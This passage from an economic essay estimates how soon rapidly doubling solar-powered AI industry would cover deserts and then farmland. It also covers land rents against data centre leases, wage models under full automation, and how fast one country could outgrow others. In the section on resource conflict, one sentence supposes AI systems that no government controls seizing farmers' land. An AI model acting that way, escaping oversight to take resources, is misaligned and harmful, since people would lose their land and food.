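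If the panels went on farmland, the effect on food would depend mostly on which farmland. The 1.5 million square kilometres in the third row would fit within the 2 million that now grow fuel, fibre and other non-food crops, with no loss of food. Panels covering the same area would displace about 0.4% of the calories people eat if they were on average grazing land, and about 16% if they were on fields that grow food for people directly.

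## How soon growth would reach farmland, and how much sparing it would slow growth

Running the whole world on solar power would take an area equal to about 3% of its farmland, which is easy to spare. If industry then doubled six or eight times, there would not be enough land for both panels and farms. None of the studies so far gives a date for this. The dates below are new estimates from the studies' figures, calculated by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings left before land runs short.

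### Counting the doublings

The world uses 18 TW of energy, and Binder's thin panels would produce about 6 PW if they covered all the land on Earth. The number of doublings in between is:

log₂(6,000 / 18) = 8.4

Today's American solar farms produce 12 watts per square metre instead of 40, so they would reach their limit sooner on the same land.

| Starting point and type of panel | Power from all land | Doublings | Two years per doubling | One year | One month |
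|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All energy use (18 TW), thin panels | 6 PW | 8.4 | 17 years | 8.4 years | 8 months |
| All energy use, Handmer's 10 acres per megawatt | 3.7 PW | 7.7 | 15 years | 7.7 years | 8 months |
| All energy use, existing solar farms | 1.8 PW | 6.6 | 13 years | 6.6 years | 7 months |
| AI data centres alone (30 GW), thin panels | 6 PW | 17.6 | 35 years | 18 years | 18 months |

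Some combinations in the table are more realistic than others. Binder expects an economy that runs on today's solar and nuclear technology to double in closer to two years than one, so existing solar farms fit best with the two-year column, which gives 13 years. Doubling every month would require both thin panels and much faster production of machinery. With today's machinery, even free energy would only cut the doubling time to five and a half months, and 8.4 doublings would then take almost four years.

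The table also assumes that industry is already growing at full speed. In Binder's model of the transition, the first two doublings of electricity output take six to seven years in total. If output doubled every year after that, thin panels would cover all the land about 13 years after full automation.

The count from total energy use is a better guide than the last row, which covers a case where AI computing grows and everything else stays the same size. That is unlikely, because data centres need chip factories, steel and power plants. It also takes nine doublings for AI data centres to use nearly as much energy as the whole world does now, and they would need little land until then.

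In an interview on Climate Now's *The evidence for peak fossil energy*, the energy strategist Kingsmill Bond says the world has 100 times as much land available for solar and wind power as it would need to get all its energy from them. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, as in the table's third row, although Bond counts available land and the table counts all land. He was explaining why land will not hold back the replacement of fossil fuels, and a hundredfold margin is plenty for that. Bartlett's letter writer in Boulder felt just as safe because there was 15 times as much open land as people had built on.

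### Which land would fill up first

Solar panels could start to displace farms well before they covered most land, or only when little other land was left, depending on where owners put them. For example, owners could fill the deserts first, then scrub, tundra and wetland, then farms, and leave forests, ice and towns until last.

| Land covered so far | Area (million km²) | Doublings with thin panels | Doublings with existing solar farms |
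|---|---|---|---|
| Desert and other barren land | 20 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Scrub, tundra, wetland and lakes as well | 44 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Farmland as well | 92 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Forest, ice and towns as well | 149 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

With thin panels and yearly doubling, industry would not reach farmland for more than six and a half years, but would then cover all of it in 13 months. Farmers and anyone who depends on them would have very little time to react if they waited until the first fields disappeared.

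The second row is optimistic, since much of the tundra is dark for months and panels on wetland might sink. If only half of this land were usable, industry would reach the farms about five months earlier.

### The cost of sparing farmland

Suppose governments keep a share *s* of the land away from industry. Industry can then grow only to (1 − *s*) times the size it could otherwise reach, so it arrives at its limit sooner. The difference is:

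doublings lost = log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

The formula does not include the starting size of industry or the power from each square metre, because both affect the two dates equally. How much sparing farmland would slow growth is therefore much more certain than when the land would run out.

For a third of the land, the formula gives 0.58 doublings, or seven months if industry doubles every year. Ice sheets are of little use for solar power. Without them, farming's share rises to 36% of the remaining 134 million square kilometres. The next table starts from this ice-free land.

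| Land kept from industry | Land left (million km²) | Doublings lost | Time lost at two years per doubling | At one year | At one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland only | 118 | 0.18 | 4 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| All farmland | 86 | 0.64 | 15 months | 8 months | 19 days |
| Farmland and forest | 45 | 1.57 | 3 years | 19 months | 7 weeks |
| Everything except desert | 20 | 2.74 | 5½ years | 33 months | 12 weeks |

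Keeping off farmland would not slow industry's growth before the limit in any of these cases. After growing for years, an industry that spared farmland would have to stop growing about eight months earlier than one that used it.

Sparing the farmland would delay growth by only eight months, but that delay means industry would end up 36% smaller. If industry could later expand at sea or in space, its owners would lose only some time. Otherwise, it would stay 36% smaller for as long as the protection lasted. An owner who cares mainly about the next few years has little reason to want the farmland, but one who plans for centuries has more.

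The number of doublings lost rises steeply as the protected share of land approaches 100%. Protecting half the land gives up one doubling, protecting 90% gives up 3.3, and protecting 99% gives up 6.6.

The formula also treats every square metre as equally useful. If the protected land is close to factories and the rest is far away, industry has to build longer power lines. In Binder's design with batteries, lengthening the line from 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres raises the energy payback time from about 10 days to 28. Growth would be slower from the beginning, which could delay it by more than eight months. Owners could avoid most of this delay by building the factories in the desert too.

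### Whether heat would stop growth first

80,000 Hours calls waste heat the toughest of Earth's limits "to engineer your way out of". An extra 510 TW of heat would add one watt per square metre of Earth's surface and warm the planet by about 0.8°C. Thin solar panels producing that much power would cover less than a tenth of the land.

An economy that ran on nuclear power would add one watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface when it generated about 170 TW of electricity, after 3.2 doublings. Its power plants would then occupy about 0.7 million square kilometres, equal to less than 2% of the world's farmland, so heat would limit its growth long before land did.

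How soon solar power would reach farmland depends on the site. Panels on pale desert add about 1.25 watts of heat per watt of electricity, so the added heat would reach one watt per square metre of Earth's surface at about 410 TW. With thin panels, that would take half of the world's deserts, so industry would never need farmland if governments held it to that limit. It would fill the deserts only if people accepted roughly twice as much warming, about 1.6°C. Existing solar farms spread their panels out more and would fill the deserts at 240 TW, before reaching the heat limit.

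A limit on heat could make farmland more attractive for solar panels. A panel on crops or grass adds only about half a watt of heat per watt of electricity. Under the same limit, panels on fields could therefore supply around 1,000 TW, which is 1.3 doublings more than the 410 TW from panels in deserts. Governments that wanted to protect both the climate and farms would have to write the heat limit and the farmland rules together, or require panels that reflect the infrared light they cannot use.

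### Land as a fixed factor

Economists usually expect a shortage of land to slow growth gradually. They treat land as a fixed factor, meaning an input whose quantity investment cannot increase, and assume that more machinery can partly make up for it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, analyse a model of this kind. With full automation and a land share of 5%, it becomes:

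*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.95 × *W*^0.05

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital (including robots), and *W* is land. The exponent 0.05 is the share of income that goes to landowners. Trammell and Korinek use 5% as an example because natural resources' share of income is now below that and not rising much.

If capital grows a thousandfold and neither land nor technology changes, output grows by 1,000^0.95, or about 700 times. Each machine adds less because it has less land to work with, so the return on capital falls to 1,000^−0.05 of its old level, a drop of 29%.

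Sparing farmland would not slow growth much. In the earlier example of steelworks and machine shops, the machines could produce 80% of their own stock each year and lost 10% to wear. After thousandfold growth with a land share of 5%, they could produce 57% of their stock a year. Growth would have slowed from 70% to 47% a year, and the doubling time would have risen from one year to a year and a half. The thousandfold growth would take about 12 years, compared with ten if land did not matter.

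Without better technology, growth in this model eventually stops, when the machines can build only enough new ones to replace those that wear out. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* includes a simulation in which a fixed factor such as land, minerals or sunlight has a 10% share, and capital slowly approaches a maximum. In the machine example, growth stops after 30 doublings with a 10% share and after 60 with a 5% share.

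Output can keep growing if technology keeps improving. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of income. If that share were 5%, technology that improved by 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year. Today, with labour as the scarce input, the same 1% improvement supports growth of only about 1.5% a year.

### The land objection

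In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that land or energy could run short before growth became explosive, which they define as world output rising by at least 30% a year. They estimate that explosive growth requires output to rise by at least 0.68% for every 1% increase in all the inputs that people can add to, because improving technology would supply the rest. If land's share is 5%, output would rise by 0.95%, well above the threshold. Land's share would have to be about a third to prevent explosive growth in this way.

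They also find room for output to grow by around two orders of magnitude, since about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up. More precisely, the habitable area is 67 times the built-up area, which allows six doublings. At 30% growth a year, output would use up the land in 16 years.

They start with a 40% chance that a new obstacle would appear before growth had sped up tenfold, based on how rarely growth has met new obstacles in the past. After looking at land, energy and capital in detail, they lower this estimate and judge it "unlikely" that a shortage of any of these would block explosive growth.

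That seems right for growth of 30% a year, but it does not show that farms would be safe. Almost half of habitable land is farmland, and the calculation includes it as room for growth. If industry stayed off farmland, the room would shrink from 67-fold to about 35-fold, again losing roughly one doubling. But built-up land includes a lot of houses and gardens, which would not have to multiply along with the robots, so factories could grow more than 67-fold on habitable land as long as their power came from elsewhere.

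### When growth would slow and when it would stop

Solar panels would cover all the planet's land after eight or nine doublings, so the economists' equation cannot be right about the distant future when it gives a limit of 60. The limit is so high because, in the equation, more machinery can always replace land, however little land there is for each machine.

This assumption is fair for a while. Owners can build taller factories, put solar panels closer together and buy more efficient ones. Going from 12 to 40 watts per square metre is an increase of 1.7 doublings. But panels with two light-absorbing layers cannot turn more than about 46% of sunlight into electricity, so improving on Binder's 25% would add less than one more doubling. After that, spending more would get little extra power from the same ground.

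The result depends heavily on how easily machinery can replace land. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the equation above. If it were 0.5 and land still had a 5% share of income today, a thousandfold increase in capital would raise output less than 20-fold, compared with 700-fold when the elasticity is 1. Land's share of income would rise from 5% to 98%. Its low share today is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after ten doublings of capital.

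*Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) similarly argues that, in economic theory generally, assuming land keeps a constant share of income as other inputs grow is much stronger than assuming land is useful. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that an input machinery cannot easily replace would eventually stop growth, but consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. Growing five-thousandfold takes a little over 12 doublings, which would take nearly three centuries at 3% growth a year but about 12 years if industry doubled every year.

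The gradual model fits best in the early years, when there is still empty desert and owners can make much better use of each site. The count of doublings fits better later, when panels are close to their physical limits and the cheap land is full. Growth would probably slow somewhat before then, so the dates in the first two tables are more likely to be too early than too late.

### Growing food on less land

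Better farming could free some land without reducing the food supply, but this would give industry at most 0.64 doublings, the gain from taking all the farmland.

Slashdot's *After Millennia of Agricultural Expansion, the World Has Passed 'Peak Agricultural Land'* reports that the world already grows more food on less farmland. The change is slow, since FAO's figures for 2001 to 2023 imply that the value of output per hectare doubles about every 30 years. If AI and robots doubled all yields within a few years, they would free 24 million square kilometres. If industry doubled every year, that land would give it room for about four more months of growth.

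Feeding fewer animals would free more land and would not require better technology. Grazing takes up 32 million square kilometres, and feed crops take up another 6 million. If people stopped eating animal products, they could replace the lost protein by growing beans and grain on about 5 million square kilometres of the feed cropland, at today's average yields of protein from food crops. All the pasture would then be free, giving industry room for another five or six months of growth if it doubled every year.

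Farmers could reduce their herds within a few years, but people would have to want to eat fewer animal products. So far they have been eating more, and the share of crop calories available for people to eat has been falling. Herders in dry regions also often have no other way to make a living from their land.

Food factories would need even less land. Some companies already grow edible microbes on hydrogen made with electricity, though only in small amounts. Eight billion people need about 1 TW of food energy. If factories could turn a fifth of their electricity into food energy, they would use 5 TW. Solar farms like today's could supply that from about 0.4 million square kilometres, which is less than 1% of today's farmland.

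Five terawatts is more than a quarter of the energy the world now uses, so food factories could not replace farms soon. After five doublings it would be under 1% of the total, and a fast-growing economy could easily supply it. But if industry could cover all farmland in about one doubling time, the food factories would have to be running before that expansion began. People would also have to trust the factories, because they could not quickly go back to farming after giving up the fields.

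Farmers could also put panels above their crops. Panels shading a third of all cropland would cover 5.3 million square kilometres and supply about 210 TW if they produced as much per square metre as Binder's thin panels. That is nearly 12 times today's energy use, but it would extend the growth of an industry that doubles every year by only one month. Binder's panels are plastic sheets that lie on the ground, while panels above crops would need frames, which take more steel and time to build. Shade helps some crops in hot, dry places but would reduce most grain harvests.

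### Using deserts and seas instead

Deserts offer much more room than any change in farming, at least at first. They could hold 800 TW of thin panels, more than 40 times the world's current energy use. Builders could also start quickly. McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* quotes a December 2024 industry study that found that suitable sites for off-grid solar data centres in the American Southwest "are known" and that building there is probably faster than most alternatives.

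However, deserts are spread very unevenly. A country without one would have to build on its own farmland, import power or products, or move its industry abroad.

The sea covers about 361 million square kilometres, nearly two and a half times as much as the land. Floating panels might also add less heat, because seawater reflects only about 6% of sunlight and a panel might reflect 10%. But nobody has built solar farms on the open ocean at anything like this scale. To survive storms and salt, they would need heavier materials, so they would take longer to generate as much energy as it took to make them. Covering much of the sea would also darken the water and kill the plankton that most ocean life depends on.

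If panels at sea worked as well as panels on land, they would add about 1.9 doublings to the limit for ice-free land. Sparing all farmland would then delay growth by less than two months instead of eight, because farmland would be under a tenth of the area that industry could use. Using even a fraction of the sea would shorten the delay considerably.

### Why disputes would start early

The dates for filling up the land assume that owners build on empty land first. But builders want flat land with water, near roads and power lines, and growing cities have taken almost two-thirds of their new land from the most fertile cropland.

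Suppose solar power spread in the same way. Solar farms like today's would need 1.5 million square kilometres to supply the world's present energy use, and about 0.95 million of that would be cropland. If that area doubled a little over four more times, all the cropland would be gone. If the panels had gone into deserts and scrub first, the same growth would not yet have used any cropland. This is an extreme case, because panels need much less water and fewer roads than a city does, and rising land prices would push them elsewhere. Still, it shows that the choice of sites could matter more than the total amount of land.

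Disputes over land have already begun. According to Van de Graaf, competition over AI is as much about energy, land, water, chips and minerals as about algorithms. PBS's *Why communities are revolting against data centers* covers disputes in American towns, and The Inktelligence (2025), a newsletter, reports worries in Virginia, Oregon, Arizona and Texas about losing rural and agricultural land, and about noise, traffic and water. Even on Masley's higher estimate, American data centres will occupy an area equal to about 0.1% of the country's farmland in 2028. People are already objecting, although that area would have to double about ten more times before data centres alone could fill the farmland.

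Local opposition could slow industry more than sparing all the world's farmland would. American federal environmental reviews take more than four years, according to Moontower Meta's *Memorable sections from Casey Handmer on Dwarkesh*. An industry that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in four years. If every large desert project had to wait for such a review while private farmland was available immediately, builders would have a strong reason to choose the farmland. A government that wanted to spare farms could approve large areas of desert before builders needed them.

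## Whether farming could be outbid for land

Approving desert sites early would make farmland less attractive to builders, but would not stop them from using it. Where the law allows either use, land goes to whoever offers the owner the most, so farmers would have to bid against solar companies and data centre developers.

### What a farmer can bid

Land rent is the yearly payment for using a piece of land. The most a farmer can afford to pay is what the crop sells for minus the cost of seed, fertiliser, machinery and the farmer's own time. Competition from other farmers pushes the rent towards that maximum.

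American cropland rented for an average of $160 an acre in 2026 and pasture for $16.50 (Munch 2026, *Farmland Values Climb to New Highs as Cash Rents Hold Near Records*). The most productive land in Illinois rented for $384 an acre (Worrell, Tsay and Schnitkey 2026, *Rents and Prices Outlook*).

Land prices depend on the future rents buyers expect. Cropland averaged $5,830 an acre in 2025 and $6,020 in 2026, according to USDA NASS's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026). The price has risen from 20 times the yearly rent in 1998 to 36 times now. Zulauf and Sherrick (2026), in *The Dramatic Change in US Ag Land Price-Rent Ratio*, tested crop profits, biofuel demand and interest rates as explanations for this rise, and none was statistically significant.

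### Crops, solar power and computing

The table compares what an acre can produce in a year with what its owner can get by renting it out.

| Use | Yearly sales per acre | Yearly rent per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Grazing | – | $16.50 |
| Crops (sales are for maize) | $850 | $160 on average, $384 for the best Illinois land |
| Solar power | $13,400 | mostly $1,000–3,000 |
| Computing run on solar power | $1.2 million | about the same as for solar power |

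The maize figure is the average American yield in 2025 multiplied by $4.54 a bushel, the price Illinois farm managers expect. The solar figure is the measured output of the median American plant, 447 megawatt-hours per acre, multiplied by an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour. The computing figure is based on Binder's server rent of $140,000 a year and Handmer's figure of ten acres of panels per megawatt.

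The solar rents come from a survey of Illinois farm managers. AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026) reports that none of them saw a new solar or wind lease below $1,000 an acre, 2.6 times the rent of the best farmland. About half had a farm that entered a new solar or wind agreement in the first six months of 2026. Most said an active lease raises a farm's sale price by only 1–15%, much less than such rents would seem to justify. Wind turbines take up little of a field, which may explain part of the gap.

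Handmer said that solar power brings in 50 to 100 times as much revenue per acre as American farming, according to a 2025 interview summary by TBPN Digest. The ratio in the table is about 16. If panels were packed as tightly as Handmer assumes, an acre would produce about 2,200 megawatt-hours, and the ratio would be nearly 80. His claim therefore fits the solar farms he would like to build more closely than it fits existing ones.

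Farmers could also raise their bids. An Illinois farmer who sells $850 of maize per acre and pays the state's average rent of $261 has about $590 for everything else. To match a solar company's offer of $2,000 per acre, the farmer would need sales of about $2,600, so the price of maize would have to triple. If panels took enough farmland to make food scarce, the price could rise that far.

Consumers in rich countries could afford the food if cropland rented for $2,000 an acre a year. The world has about 0.47 acres of cropland per person, which would cost $75 a year at the average American rent and $940 at $2,000 an acre. But $940 is most of the yearly income of someone living on the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. Poor people's diets need less land than average, but grain trades on a world market, so high bids for land in rich countries would raise food prices in poor ones too. The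 poorest people could go hungry long before industry outbid farming as a whole.

### What the land earns and what the chips earn

In the interview with Patel, Handmer argued that desert covered with panels that power AI chips is worth far more than the most productive farmland people have ever had. He put the output of one acre at "a thousand humans' worth of cognition". His own assumptions give a hundred, because he treats a megawatt as a thousand humans and needs ten acres to supply it. (On Binder's central estimate, an acre could indeed replace about a thousand workers.)

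Most of the value on an acre used for a data centre comes from the chips. Patel and Handmer estimated that a five-gigawatt data centre would need about $250 billion of chips and 50,000 acres, or $5 million of chips per acre. Handmer estimated that the land would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about 0.1% of the total.

In Binder's example, a $425,000 server rents for $140,000 a year. If it lasts four years, replacing it takes $106,000 a year, and the remaining $34,000 has to cover electricity, staff and interest, which leaves little for the landowner. The landowner also can't demand more than the company would save by not building elsewhere, and there is plenty of desert to build on. As long as that is true, a profitable data centre can make its owner and chip supplier rich without making its land expensive.

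Some data centre land is nevertheless very expensive. Fairfax County, in northern Virginia, agreed to sell about 41.7 acres to a developer for $166.8 million, according to its *Sale of County-Owned Land at 3721 Stonecroft Boulevard*. That is $4 million an acre, more than 600 times the average price of cropland. Avison Young's *Quantity versus quality* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for 3% of American sales of development land in the first quarter of 2026, but 30% of the money spent.

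Such prices mostly reflect access to electricity and permission to build. CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026) calls electricity one of the largest hurdles for new data centres. At Binder's server rent, a megawatt of computing brings in almost $1 million a month and takes up only 1.5 to 3 acres. A site that let a company open 6 to 12 months sooner could justify $4 million an acre even if the soil were worthless. Ordinary fields without a grid connection sell for far less. In Indiana, land about to leave farming averages $27,260 an acre, against $12,121 for average farmland, according to Purdue University (2026).

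During an industrial explosion, investors who bought farmland early because they expected it to become scarce would give up large returns on machinery. A dollar invested in machinery at Binder's growth rate of 0.59 becomes $1.80 after a year. To match that return, an acre bought for $6,020 would have to be worth about $11,000 after one year and $114,000 after five. Builders would therefore have good reason to put their money into machines and buy land only when they needed it.

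Land could rent for much more once builders had filled the deserts. Binder's thin panels could produce about 1,400 megawatt-hours per acre a year, worth some $43,000 at the same assumed price. The panels would be very cheap, so landowners could charge nearly that much in rent if no empty land were left.

### Barnett's argument about wages

Whether people could still buy food at such rents depends on what they earn. Matthew Barnett argues in an article for Epoch AI that AGI could eventually push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. His equation is the one given earlier for output, technology, capital and land, with labour, *L*, added:

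*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

The exponents add up to 1. Labour includes AI workers, because Barnett assumes they can do any job a person can. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *aY*/*L*.

Wages could fall at first because AI workers multiply faster than factories and railways. If labour earned 60% of income and the number of workers rose tenfold before anyone built more factories, wages would fall by 60%. The shortage of factories would end as machines built more of them, but land would stay scarce. If labour and capital both grow *m*-fold on the same land, the wage is multiplied by *m*^(−*c*).

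Better technology can offset the fall in wages, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it might continue to for many years. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers lowers wages. A human workforce would stop growing when wages reached subsistence, but AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so wages could keep falling below that level.

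Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He allows for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers.

His equation alone gives a much milder result than these odds suggest. With a land share of 5%, thousandfold growth in labour and capital cuts wages by only 29%, and a 41% improvement in technology would cancel that. But if machinery cannot easily replace land, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same growth would cut wages to about 1/2,600 of their old level. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to do without land, and in his equation he assumes it is fairly easy.

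The speed of growth also affects Barnett's odds. He expects land to limit wages only in the long run, but a fast-growing industry could cover all land with solar panels about 13 years after full automation, which would leave little time for technology to compensate.

Machinery has raised wages for two centuries because most machines needed workers to run them, which made each worker more productive. A common objection is that AI is also machinery, but a machine that needs no worker competes with people instead of making them more productive.

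### Where comparative advantage fails

Another reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose a robot can lay 100 bricks or cook 10 meals in an hour, and a person can lay 10 bricks or cook 5 meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the robot could lay 10 bricks, but the person could lay only 2. If the person cooks and the robot lays bricks, both gain by trading at any rate between 2 and 10 bricks a meal.

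Barnett accepts this but points out that it doesn't establish whether the person earns enough to eat. Trade leaves people better off than they would be without it, but they may still be very poor.

The missing condition can be written down. Let *w* be the yearly wage, *h* the land needed to feed one worker, *r* the yearly rent per acre and *c* the worker's other living costs. A worker who has no other income can survive only if:

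*w* ≥ *rh* + *c*

Comparative advantage guarantees that *w* is above zero, but this inequality can still fail because *r* depends on what someone else would pay for the land. The reply fails when the land needed to feed a worker would earn more in another use than the worker has left after other living costs.

On Binder's figures, robot labour would cost about 8% of present wages, or $5,600 a year for work that now costs $70,000. If human wages fell to that level and growing one person's food still took 0.47 acres, rent of $12,000 an acre per year would use up the whole wage. That rent is about six times a typical solar lease today, but much less than the $43,000 of electricity that thin panels could produce per acre.

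At the efficiency assumed earlier, food factories would need only about 50 square metres of solar panels per person, or 0.012 acres. Rent would have to reach about $450,000 an acre to use up the whole $5,600, before counting the cost of the factories. For people who rely on wages, reducing the land needed for food could therefore matter more than finding work they are relatively good at.

### Wages and the cost of computing

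*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. It assumes that computers can eventually do all work and that computing keeps growing. In its model, wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same job. If AI needs a lot of computing to replace a nurse, the nurse can still earn a lot.

Binder's central estimate is that renting enough computing to replace one worker would cost only $1,100 a year. If AI were less efficient, it would cost more, which would protect wages.

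Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they do now, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much. A wage of $1,100 could meet this minimum if machine-made goods became cheap enough. Labour's share of income would still approach zero. If computers could do 99 times as much work as all people together, labour would receive at most about 1% of income.

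The proof assumes that human skill and computing are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it breaks down if there are others, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. Land is the obvious example. The prices of cars and clothes might fall along with wages, but the price of a field would not if a solar company wanted it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

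### Who owns the land

Restrepo argues that even if land is scarce, wages and land rents taken together would still rise. That helps people who own land. Someone who owned half an acre of good cropland could grow food on it, however much a solar company offered for it, or rent it out and buy food with the money. A worker who owned nothing would have to buy food at the same prices with only a wage.

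American farming already shows a milder version of this difference between owners and tenants. Cropland prices have risen 48% since 2020, which made owners richer, while tenants pay 15% more rent and gain nothing from the higher prices. Nearly 40% of American farmland is leased (Rogelberg 2026, *American billionaires are showing off their farmland for elaborate hobbies*).

Shares in chip or robot companies, a pension or a government payment would protect people just as well as land. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare for this reason. He expects people could live comfortably on investments, welfare and charity even if their wages were worthless, though he warns that they might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Restrepo suggests that governments could pay a universal income or treat computing as a public resource and share its returns.

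The payments would not have to be large compared with the economy, because after five doublings, food factories could feed everyone with less than 1% of the world's energy. If people still went hungry, it would be because owners and governments had not shared a very small part of what they had.

### Horses and tractors

Farm horses are a useful historical test because machines replaced them at almost everything. In the late 1910s, American farms had about 26 million horses and mules. Feeding all the country's horses and mules took about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of harvested cropland. By 1960, only about 3 million were left, and their feed took around 5 million acres.

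The change took a little over 40 years. Most of the land stayed in farming, and farmers used it to grow food for people, feed for cattle, pigs and chickens, and later a lot of soybeans. The extra crops helped push down farm prices between the world wars.

Each horse needed about 3.5 acres of crops for feed. Once a tractor could do the work more cheaply, a farmer could earn more by selling those crops than by feeding them to a horse. Horses probably kept a comparative advantage in some jobs, but farmers still replaced them because their work was now worth less than their feed would sell for.

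The example supports Barnett's reasoning about wages but is a poor guide to what would happen to people. Unlike horses, people can own land, vote and collect pensions. Tractors also ran on oil from underground, so replacing horses freed land for people to use. Solar-powered robots would need land, though less per worker than it takes to grow a person's food. The switch to tractors also took 40 years, so farmers could let most horses grow old without replacing them, whereas an industry that doubled every year could go from its first fields to covering all farmland in about 13 months.

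### Farmers who refuse to sell

Owners do not always take the highest bid. A Pennsylvania farmer refused nearly $16 million from data centre developers (Roepel 2026, *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers*), and a Kentucky family refused $26 million to convert their farmland (Tom's Hardware, *Kentucky family snubs $26 million offer to convert their farmland*). GlobeSt's *Some farmers are rejecting massive data center buyouts* (2026) lists offers of $80 million and of $120,000 an acre, about 20 times the average price of cropland. Some owners refused even when developers told them to name their price, including one who said, "My entire life is nothing but the land."

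Local governments have also blocked projects that owners might have accepted. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* reports moratoriums across 500 jurisdictions and 70% public opposition. The former farm bureau chief argues that a blocked $6.3 billion project will move to willing neighbours.

He is probably right for now, since plenty of owners are willing. In the Illinois survey, developers or brokers had approached 26% of farm managers about data centres within six months, mostly looking for 100 to 250 acres. Local governments also have reasons to agree. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres occupy 3% of the land and provide 38% of the county's general revenue, according to Masley.

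The refusals show that ownership and local politics can keep particular fields in farming even when developers offer far more than the fields are worth as farmland. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in a land shortage, because a developer who is refused one site today can find another. If all the willing neighbours had already sold, developers would have much more reason to raise their offers, lobby for laws that force sales, or support seizing the land.

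Many refusals also end when the owner dies. In the Illinois survey, estates made up 64% of farmland sellers and working farmers only 8%, so heirs often sell land that the previous owner kept. With ordinary growth, these sales would gradually bring most farms onto the market. If industry doubled every year, its demand for land could extend to all farmland while many of the present owners were still alive and able to refuse.

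## How long a conflict over resources would last

Farmers who refuse to sell can keep their land only while someone enforces their right to it. A stronger country could seize the land, and so could AI systems that no government controlled. People who ask how long such a conflict would last may mean any of four durations. The last column gives an example of each, assuming industry doubles every year.

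| Duration | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time before rivals need the same resources | How many doublings still fit | 6½ years until industry needs farmland, if it fills deserts and scrub first |
| Time for one side to outgrow the other | The difference between their growth rates | 13 years to go from 1% to 99% of all output, if the other side stands still |
| Length of any open fight | Weapons, politics and what each side can bear | More than a year, the average for modern wars |
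| Delay a winner accepts by leaving others their share | How large that share is | 8 months for all farmland |

The average length of wars comes from Free Range Stats' *Durations of wars* (2026), and the land figures assume thin solar panels and ignore ice sheets. The length of a war can differ greatly from the delay caused by sparing farmland. A winner that spares farms might lose eight months of growth after a war that lasted a week, or after no war.

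### How fast one side outgrows another

Suppose two sides have outputs *A* and *B*, which grow at the rates *a* and *b*. After *t* years, the ratio of their outputs is:

(*A* / *B*) × e^((*a* − *b*)*t*)

Only the difference between the growth rates matters. A side with 1% of total output produces 1/99 as much as everyone else, and a side with 99% produces 99 times as much. To get from one to the other, the ratio has to rise 99 × 99, or 9,801 times. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so:

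time from 1% to 99% = 9.2 / (*a* − *b*)

A side that starts with a larger share needs less time.

| Starting share | Doubling yearly, rivals stand still | Doubling yearly, rivals every two years | Doubling every four weeks, rivals stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 years | 27 years | 1 year |
| 25% | 8 years | 16 years | 7–8 months |
| 50% | 7 years | 13 years | 6 months |

Most of the change in each side's share of output happens in the middle of the period. In the first case, the smaller side would have only 7% of output after three years, pass 50% in the seventh year, and reach 91% after ten.

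A head start, unlike faster growth, does not keep increasing the leader's share of output. In Binder's example, two countries double their production every year and one has a two-year lead. The leader produces four times as much as the other, or 80% of their combined output, and its share stays at 80% as long as both keep doubling at the same speed. At that rate, a country would need a head start of more than six and a half years over an otherwise equal rival to reach 99%.

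Different rates of saving could also let one country outgrow another. In the earlier example of two equal countries that could both grow at 0.80 a year, one reinvested everything and the other only half. Their growth rates differ by 0.40 a year, so the first country would need 11 or 12 years to reach 99% of their combined output. The second would have plenty of time to notice and save more.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

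Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, thinks a leading country might do this without attacking anyone. His argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is that growth would speed up as an economy got larger. In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the starting output, and *k* sets how strongly output raises the growth rate. If one country starts with twice the output of another, its growth rate is twice as high, and the gap keeps widening. By the time the larger country has 99% of their combined output, it has grown 98-fold and the smaller one has not quite doubled.

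Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, the American share would rise from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

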